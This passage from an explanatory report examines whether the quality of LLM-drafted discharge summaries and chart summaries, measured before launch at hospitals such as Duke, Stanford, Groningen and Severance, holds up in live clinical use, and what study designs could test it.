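| Repeated blind rating of live drafts | Changes in draft quality over time | Why quality changed, and whether errors survive editing |
| Staged rollout | The effect of introducing the tool, separate from other changes in the hospital | How much of the effect comes from the tool and how much from training and attention |
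| Randomised trial | The effect of having the tool on finished documents, time or patients | Whether the effect is the same for other users, tasks and periods |

A hospital can learn more from a silent run if it later runs the same configuration on the same charts once they are complete. Mrs. Keller's case would then have two drafts, one generated the night before she went home and one generated from her finished chart. The patient, model and prompt are the same, so a consistent difference across many such pairs must come from the notes.

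When the hospital repeats the blind rating, it can again mix in old drafts, this time from the original test, to check whether the raters have become stricter.

In a staged rollout, departments get the tool on different dates, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If cardiology gets the tool in March and orthopaedics in May, and each department's summaries improve only then, a new hospital-wide template can't be the explanation. The Louvain launch that Yuksel describes was staged only in a weaker sense, because the hospital-wide release after the pilot left no departments for comparison.

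A randomised trial provides the best evidence that a tool causes a benefit. It doesn't automatically provide the best evidence about routine use.

### Duke's randomised trial of Scout

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Duke's chart search tool prospectively, meaning they planned the comparison and recruited participants before collecting results. The participants weren't caring for the patients in the charts.

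Senior physicians in seven specialties each designed a task, such as preparing a case for a tumour board (a meeting at which specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment), and picked ten charts they knew well. Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff completed ten cases each. They used Scout for five cases and only the EHR for the other five, and were randomly assigned which to use first. They were supposed to verify Scout's output before submitting it. The physician who designed the task then scored each result from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used Scout.

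Scout cut the typical time per case from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes and perceived workload from 32.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. The team had set a non-inferiority margin for quality of half a point, which is half the distance between two adjacent grades in the scoring guide.

| | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
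| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

All three intervals lie above −0.5, so Scout passed. Participants nevertheless thought they had performed slightly worse with it.

This is good evidence that Scout saves time on such tasks without lowering average quality, but rare failures may barely change an average. If one result in 50 fell from 8 points to 0 and the rest stayed the same, average accuracy would drop by only 0.16 points, too small a drop for the trial to rule out. The scores also reflect the joint work of participant and tool, so they don't show how good Scout's own answers were.

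In the trial, unlike in routine use, the physicians chose the charts, nobody's treatment depended on the result, and the team excluded participants who already knew the patients. Duke's live pilot ran at about the same time, from late September to the end of December 2025, and its users asked 6,641 questions of their own. More than half of the questions called for broad chart summaries or similar documentation, and only 80 concerned discharge or other transitions of care. Users rated 4.2% of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and 62.5% of these ratings were a 4 or 5. This figure can't be compared with the trial scores because the tasks, raters and scale were different and users chose which answers to rate.

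An automated fact check could have allowed a comparison between the trial and the pilot, but Gao and colleagues report its results only for the trial's 70 cases. They also rechecked five outputs by hand. The software had flagged 17 of the 187 claims in these outputs, but 11 of the 17 had support in the chart. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in this small sample from 9.1% to 3.2%. Two of the six remaining claims were true but lacked a proper citation.

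Duke could test whether the trial result carries over to routine use by drawing a random sample of live questions and having specialists score the answers with the trial's scoring guide. It would also need scores for Scout's unedited answers in the trial, because the published scores are for answers that include participants' corrections.

### Do better summaries make patients safer?

Mrs. Keller benefits from a good draft only if her physician signs a correct summary, her family doctor receives it in time and reads the line about the nodule, and someone orders the scan. Ratings of summaries cover only the start of this process. A mediocre summary that arrives the same evening may help her more than an excellent one that arrives ten days late.

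Serious harm is rare and has many causes, so a trial that measures it has to be large. If 15% of patients return to hospital within a month, a trial needs about 19,500 discharges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 14%. A trial needs far fewer patients if it measures an outcome that the summary affects more directly, such as whether patients who need a follow-up test get one. If 60% of them currently do, about 1,470 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 65%. The hospital would have to identify the necessary tests from the chart, because a list taken from the summaries would exclude any test that a summary left out.

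Reporting guidelines make it easier to see which part of this chain a study has tested. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale live studies of AI decision support. Researchers following it describe the setting, the users and their training, the version of the system, and any changes made to it during the study. They also report errors, risks to patients, and how users worked with the system, including how often users departed from its recommendations. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers both live and retrospective studies of language models in healthcare. Researchers following it report details such as the model version, the prompts, the source and dates of the data, and the raters' qualifications and agreement.

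Both guidelines cover reporting and don't set a standard that a tool has to meet. A study can follow them perfectly and still compare drafts from before launch with signed summaries from afterwards, though readers would at least be able to notice the mismatch.

### The dispute over the NHS discharge tool

In England, doctors' organisations and the National Health Service (NHS) disagree about whether there is enough evidence to use a discharge summary tool nationally. Clinicians at Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS hospital trust in London, have used the tool since August 2025. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, it uses Claude and ChatGPT models and is the first AI medical device with NHS England as its manufacturer. National Health Executive described a national rollout as possible if trials succeed. By March 2026, Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge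 summary tool* (2026) reported that a national rollout was planned.

The tool's developers presented it to an advisory group in September 2025. According to the minutes (NHS England, *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group*, 2025), members warned that it could lose clinically relevant information. One family doctor worried that it might count as a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, for which manufacturers usually assess their own products. Members also asked whether using patients' data to validate an unfinished tool is part of those patients' care or research.

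The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, told Digital Health News that it was still concerned about how quickly the tool was being introduced, despite assurances that a human would sign off every summary. In April 2026 a BMA member of the group questioned whether generic language models are suitable at all for work that trained clinicians normally do. The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for family doctors, wants an independent evaluation showing that the tool is at least as safe and effective as current practice. It asks for tests in varied settings, including high-pressure ones, and full publication of the results.

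In the minutes of the April meeting, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the team replied that the tool complies with current law and that clinicians remain fully responsible for each summary. Clinicians themselves also write the sections on medication changes, advice given to the patient and when to seek help. The team reported that audits after discharge had found no clinical safety issues, that a "rigorous clinical performance study" had shown significantly better summaries, and that the tool cut the time taken by 30–40%. To deal with over-reliance, the team plans regular audits, and extra controls where review times or editing patterns look unsafe. A member from the data protection regulator added that clinicians who lack an approved tool may turn to unapproved ones.

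The BMA member's general objection seems weak, because generic models have done about as well as physicians in several blinded tests on past records. The regulator's point is a good reason to offer clinicians some approved tool, but it isn't evidence that this one is accurate.

The RCGP's request is much harder to answer. The April minutes don't include the performance study's sample sizes, raters, case mix or margin, or whether its cases were live. A finding of no safety issues means little without the number of summaries audited. The team keeps refining the tool in response to audits and feedback, so the current configuration may differ from the one studied. The model may well have been updated during the eight months of use up to April, but that helps only if somebody measured quality before and after each update. Results from one trust also can't show how well the tool would work elsewhere.

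Even the tool's stage is unclear. According to the same minutes, the team couldn't complete the data protection assessment until the tool reached "pilot stage", although clinicians had been using it since the previous August. Perhaps the team meant a pilot at further trusts. There was no quantitative data yet on patients' experience, and no evidence that the tool gets patients home earlier.

NHS England makes the tool and would also distribute it, so the demand for an independent evaluation is reasonable. The government has until December 2026 to decide whether to extend the contract with the Palantir-led consortium that supplies the data platform hosting the tool (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). An extension would keep the platform running but wouldn't show whether the summaries are good enough.

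### Which tool did the London study test?

The large London study reported in November 2026 tested a different tool on past patients, so it does not supply the missing evidence. The primary paper is *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, by Goldsmith and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the researchers built their own application on GPT-4o mini. That web page links to the team's earlier paper in JMIR AI, but its figures match the JAMA Network Open paper. The team next plans to study whether family doctors find such summaries useful.

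Yesil reports a median stay of only three days. The study did have a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance, and the LLM summaries met it easily. Plans and requested actions scored 3 or higher for potential harm in 26.8% of the LLM summaries and 51.5% of the clinicians'.

That margin applied to the difference between LLM and clinician, not between test and live use. A tool can do worse in live use than in testing and still be better than current practice. If approval of the Imperial drafts fell from 92% to 80% in live use, they would clearly fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, but they would still be ahead of the 70% for clinicians' summaries. Conversely, a tool whose test results hold up fully in live use may be no better than what clinicians already write. The RCGP is asking how tools compare with current practice under live conditions, which the London study didn't test.

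NHS England could make that comparison during a staged rollout by introducing the tool at further trusts in random order and randomly sampling signed summaries from trusts with and without it. Independent reviewers with access to the records could rate the summaries blind, and NHS England could judge the difference in ratings against a margin it had published beforehand. Rating the tool's unedited drafts as well would show whether their quality is consistent across trusts.

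## What happened when the same tool was studied before and after going live?

No published study seems to have used the same rating form to assess the same configuration of a summary tool before and after launch. Several hospitals have studied a tool at both stages, but most rated the quality of its summaries beforehand and measured something else afterwards, such as how often physicians used it. Stanford measured ChatEHR the same way twice, but clinicians were already using the tool both times. So we can't tell from these studies whether a tool's scores on past records stay the same or fall in routine use.

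### MedAgentBrief: missing facts and incomplete drafts

Before the pilot at Sequoia Hospital, the Stanford team had its LLM jury check MedAgentBrief's drafts for 90 key facts, three for each of 30 past patients. The team picked the patients at random from general medicine stays between January 2023 and June 2024. The median stay was five days and produced 12 progress notes, according to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*.

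With MedAgentBrief's steps, GPT-4o included 65% of key facts, up from 48%. With only 90 facts, the 65% could be off by about ten points either way. The steps raised every tested model's score but cost more and took longer. The jury also found contradictions at rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the model and method. Omissions were more common than contradictions in every system.

Omissions were the most common error in the live pilot too, where physicians reported them in 25 of 100 drafts. This is the only finding that clearly appears in both studies. But omissions were also the most common error in the UCSF studies, which tested other tools, so the match probably reflects how LLMs summarise in general and is weak evidence of whether MedAgentBrief's own results carry over to live use.

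The rates themselves can't be compared directly. The benchmark found 35% of facts missing and the pilot found omissions in 25% of drafts, which looks like a ten-point improvement. But a draft in the benchmark had three chances to leave out a key fact. If each fact had a 35% chance of being missing, independently of the others, the share of drafts with at least one missing fact would be

1 − 0.65³ = 73%

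Even if the missing facts were concentrated in as few drafts as possible, 11 of the 30 drafts (37%) would be incomplete. Physicians in the pilot reported fewer incomplete drafts, even though they could report any omission, not just three chosen facts. The contradiction figures also can't be compared directly, because the 10% to 25% is a share of key facts, while the 20% is the share of drafts in which physicians reported an inaccuracy.

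Several differences could explain the gap:

- **Model.** The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the "reasoning models" that generally scored highest in the benchmark. GPT-4o's 65% probably understates what the pilot's version could do.
- **Notes.** The benchmark drew on complete charts, including notes by dietitians and therapists. The pilot tool read only signed physician notes at midnight, which should have made omissions more likely.
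- **Patients.** The Sequoia patients were less severely ill, according to *MedAgentBrief*, so their stays were probably easier to summarise.
- **Raters.** The jury had a list of facts to look for. The physicians had to notice for themselves that something was missing, and they chose which drafts to rate.

The benchmark may also have been too strict, because its key facts came from signed discharge summaries. One of these facts, that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed, may not have been in the earlier notes.

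The comparison meets none of the seven conditions for transfer. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* sets out the team's plan to have the jury check live drafts, which would have helped. But the outcomes listed for the pilot are potential harm, use, time, workload and burnout, and do not include jury scores.

Stanford could still run the jury on stored drafts from the pilot, but it couldn't take the key facts from the signed summaries again, because physicians had used the tool's text in 57% of them. If a draft had left out Mrs. Keller's nodule and her physician had signed it without noticing, the nodule wouldn't be in the signed summary, and nobody would choose it as a key fact. The tool would then get a perfect score despite the omission. Physicians would have to choose the facts from the chart without seeing the draft or the signed summary, and do the same for the 30 benchmark patients.

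### Groningen: from quality to use

After the blinded test on one week's discharges, the hospital in Groningen gave LLM drafts to 21 residents and four physician assistants for nine weeks. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users generated 379 summaries and copied LLM text in 58.5% of admissions. The researchers could trace LLM content in only 29.1% of the final discharge letters.

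If the two percentages refer to roughly the same patients, about half of the copied drafts left no recognisable trace. Users may have rewritten the text or deleted it after a closer look, or the tracing method may miss reworded sentences. The explanation matters for judging quality, because a physician who deletes a draft may have found a serious error, whereas rewording an accurate one is a matter of taste. The gap also calls for caution with the similar figure from Sequoia, where physicians used the tool's text in 57% of discharges.

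In the pilot's survey, 86.9% of users said the tool reduced their documentation time, 60.9% said it reduced their administrative workload, and 91.3% wanted to keep using it. These percentages fit 23 respondents, of whom 20, 14 and 21 agreed. For 20 out of 23, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 97%, so a clear majority of such users probably feel that they save time. It is less certain that they actually do, since the physicians at Sequoia greatly overestimated their savings. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that documentation time remains difficult to measure accurately. They had wanted to measure it during the blinded test but couldn't get the data from the EHR.

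The pilot shows that clinicians were willing to use the drafts, but its abstract includes no quality ratings, so the results it reports don't test the scores that raters gave before launch. High use can't substitute for a rating, because clinicians may like a draft that saves typing even if they have to add the management plan every time, or one whose gaps they don't notice.

This change of measure was deliberate, as Mehri and colleagues had left the analysis of physicians' edits to a follow-up study. They also call continuous monitoring after launch crucial because clinicians may miss errors. Their group is developing an automated evaluation system for Dutch clinical texts.

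The hospital could fill the gap with its existing form. The same pool of clinicians could rate all 379 live drafts, with some of the old ones mixed in. Before launch, both raters trusted 85.3% of the 292 LLM summaries. If the true share hadn't changed, the new ratings would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of seven percentage points or more. This would be precise enough to detect a serious decline, but not a small one.

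The hospital would also have to find out which model wrote the live drafts, since Epic controls the tool's model and prompt. It would need to adjust for case mix, because 25 users don't necessarily treat the same range of patients as the departments in the blinded test. Raters should ideally have the patients' notes this time, but then they would also have to rate a sample of the old summaries with notes. Otherwise, the correctness score might drop only because raters could now see the errors.

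### ChatEHR: one measure, two live periods

Stanford's results for ChatEHR come closest to a fair comparison over time, because Shah and colleagues applied the same automated check twice.

| | July 2025 | 9 September to 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with access or training | About 150 | 1,075 |
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
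| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | About 50% |

The check is adapted from VeriFact. Software cuts each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and, for each piece, finds up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether these support each clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

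The July and autumn results both came from live use, although an appendix to the paper labels them "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment". The July summaries came from 1,137 conversations that clinicians had with the tool about real patients during its pilot. The comparison therefore shows what happened when the number of users grew about sevenfold, but it can't show whether results from an offline test carried over to live use.

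There was no comparable offline result to carry over in any case. Stanford chose ChatEHR's standing instructions using test scores for the accuracy and completeness of its answers, which can't be converted into a rate of unsupported claims per summary.

The two results are fairly good evidence of stability. Unsupported claims per summary fell by 0.16, or 6%, and the number of hallucinations hardly changed. The paper gives no confidence interval for the change, but a rough one can be estimated. If unsupported claims were distributed randomly across summaries, 29% of the July summaries and 32% of the autumn ones would have had at most one. The actual shares were much higher, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some of the summaries. In autumn, the worse half averaged at least 3.7 each.

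This uneven spread makes the averages less precise. If the standard deviation is three claims, the 90% confidence interval for the change is −0.46 to +0.14 claims. A hospital that had chosen a margin of half a claim beforehand could call the two periods equivalent. Stanford reports no such margin, and the real interval could be wider, partly because one conversation can produce several summaries.

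A stable average could also hide changes that cancel out. Summaries made up 25% of responses in July and 30% in autumn, so people may have started to ask for different kinds of summary. New users may have been less skilled at choosing data, while the training video introduced in September may have helped them improve. To separate these effects, Stanford would have to compare similar requests about similar patients, for example by splitting the results by specialty and record length.

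The figure of 2.33 is less certain than the finding that it stayed stable. For each piece of a summary, the judge receives at most 100,000 characters of the record, or very roughly 25,000 tokens (the units in which models process text). About two thirds of ChatEHR queries involved at least 120,000 tokens. If the search misses the sentence that supports a true statement, the judge will label the statement unsupported. These false alarms should affect both periods about equally, unless the later patients had longer records.

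The team manually reviewed the pilot results and found that most errors involved mixing up numbers, the order of events, or who had done what. The model also sometimes misread the overall plan, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. These errors could be trivial or dangerous. The second prompt has the judge rate the potential harm of each summary from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't report the ratings. The check doesn't cover omissions, so summaries could have become less complete without changing the results.

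### Two-thirds usable, one-eighth usable

Stanford had run two smaller pilots between February and October 2024, with very different results. Before each visit to an ear, nose and throat clinic, an LLM summarised a year of the patient's notes, including symptoms, medication, scans and the reason for referral. Three physicians used it for 29 patients over six weeks, and two thirds of the summaries were usable.

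The other pilot produced draft shift summaries for nurses from medication data, measurements and flowsheets, the tables in which nurses chart their observations. The team based the prompt on what an ideal note for a patient with acute chest pain should contain. Six nurses judged the drafts on correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm. Only an eighth of the drafts were usable, and the team concluded that both the prompt and the data needed a lot of work.

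Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the clinic pilot had one summary per patient, about 19 of 29 were usable, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 82%. But the clinic tool condensed text that physicians had written, while the nursing tool had to turn tables into prose and select the measurements that mattered from many. Nurses may also have set a different standard for "usable" than physicians did.

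A hospital can't tell from these pilots which difference mattered most, but it shouldn't treat a good result for one kind of summary as evidence about another, even within the same product. A vendor's tests on discharge summaries show little about how well its model will handle nursing handovers.

### Severance Hospital: a form used once

Severance Hospital in Seoul has what it needs to properly test whether a tool's results from before it goes live still hold afterwards. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, describe how the hospital trained a small model on Korean and English medical text and connected it to its EHR. The model drafts emergency discharge summaries and preanaesthetic assessments, which give an anaesthetist the patient's background before surgery.

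Before launch, two physicians per document type rated 100 drafts each.

| Average rating before launch | Emergency discharge summaries | Preanaesthetic assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct medical information (out of 5) | 4.73 | 3.88 |
| Consistent information (out of 5) | 4.78 | 3.29 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.14 |
| Usable without changes (out of 4) | 3.32 | 2.58 |

The lower scores for preanaesthetic assessments are further evidence that results depend on the task, though different physicians may have rated the two types. In 33 of 200 ratings, physicians thought a preanaesthetic draft would make medical decisions worse. The hospital went ahead with both tools because it urgently needed help with documentation. It shared the ratings with everyone involved and showed physicians examples of errors before they started.

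The first tool went live in November 2024. The published post-launch result is the share of emergency discharge summaries that physicians completed, which rose from 92.7% in April and May 2024 to 98.0% a year later. This improvement is useful because the next physician is more likely to have a summary to read, but the completion rate doesn't measure accuracy. Spring 2024 was also an unusual baseline. Residents across South Korea had resigned en masse, leaving large hospitals critically short of staff, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

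The hospital had also tested the emergency tool in a simulation with six physicians. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that the researchers chose the simulation's 50 cases to cover different levels of complexity. Twenty patients had seen no specialist, 20 had seen one and 10 had seen several. This mix is good for finding weaknesses, but the hospital would have to reweight the results to match its real mix of patients before comparing them with results from live use.

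Severance could check whether the ratings held by asking the same physicians to rate 100 random live drafts of each type. The hospital runs the model on its own servers, so it can keep the version fixed during the comparison, and no vendor can replace the model unnoticed. A decline seems more plausible here than with a general-purpose model, because the hospital tuned its model on just 300 examples of each document type, all from its own records. Kim and colleagues plan to study efficiency, costs, clinical impact and use at other hospitals rather than make this comparison.

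A lack of guidance may be one reason hospitals so rarely repeat their ratings. Ahmad and colleagues note that there is little guidance on monitoring such tools after launch, especially for drift and for differences between patient groups.

### A drop in a related task

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* compares a system's results on past and current records for a task related to summarisation. The system searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy that occur when the immune system attacks the patient's own organs. After testing it on past records, the researchers ran it silently on 884 notes between May and July 2025.

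The system did worse than it had on the past records. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.76 out of 1. The researchers had expected a decline and attribute it to changes in how clinicians write notes and in the mix of cases. Scores for individual side effects ranged from 0.71 for lung inflammation to 0.81 for thyroid inflammation, so a change in the mix could by itself lower the overall score.

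The side-effect detection study gives better evidence than any of the summary tools about whether results from before going live hold afterwards, because the researchers tested detection at both stages. It supports the expectation that current notes are harder for an LLM than old ones. But detecting a side effect is a narrower task than writing a summary, so the size of the drop in performance is weak evidence about discharge summaries.

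### Will the same prompt give the same results elsewhere?

At UC San Diego, Kahl and colleagues collected feedback on Epic's chart summary tool before launch, in August and September 2024. They expect similar results at other hospitals, because Epic supplies the same standard prompt to all of them.

That expectation is reasonable only for the version they tested, which used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle just 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Physicians complained about this limit in 27 comments, and one pointed out that a summary covered only two notes. The researchers mention a newer model that can take in 400,000 tokens. With such a model, many of these complaints should disappear, along with some of the 46 reports of missing information. The test would then be a poor guide to the live tool, this time because it was too pessimistic.

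A planned trial could provide much better data on live discharges. Veeva's trial listing, *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries*, gives a target of 786 consecutively discharged patients. The researchers plan to assess the safety of LLM summaries before and after residents edit them, which would show how many errors editing removes. They will also study how much the output varies and how reliable the raters are. After the randomised phase, they plan to examine whether clinicians adopt the tool. If they also repeated the quality ratings then, they could find out whether quality lasts after the trial.

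### The cases compared

| Tool | Earlier measure | Later measure | What changed between them | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBrief | 65% of key facts present with GPT-4o, and contradictions at rates of 10–25% across systems | Omissions in 25 and inaccuracies in 20 of 100 rated live drafts | Model, notes, patients, raters and measure | Omissions were the most common error in both, but the rates can't show transfer |
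| Groningen discharge summaries | Blinded quality ratings of 292 unedited LLM summaries | Text copied in 58.5% of admissions and traceable in 29.1% of final letters, with 86.9% of users reporting time saved | Measure, users and probably patients; drafts became editable | Clinicians used the drafts, but the earlier quality scores remain untested |
| ChatEHR | 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in July 2025 | 2.33 in September to December 2025 | Number of users, and probably their patients and requests | The measured error rate stayed about the same as live use widened |
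| Stanford's pre-visit and nursing summaries | Two thirds and one eighth usable in separate pilots | None reported | Not applicable | A result for one task is a poor guide to another |
| Severance emergency discharge summaries | 4.73 out of 5 for correct medical information | Completion rate of 98.0%, up from 92.7% before the tool | Measure, and possibly staffing | More summaries were completed, but their accuracy in live use is unknown |
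| Detection of immune-related side effects | Retrospective test on past records | F1 of 0.76 in a silent run, lower than before | Notes and case mix | Performance fell on current notes, though in a different task and before clinicians saw the output |
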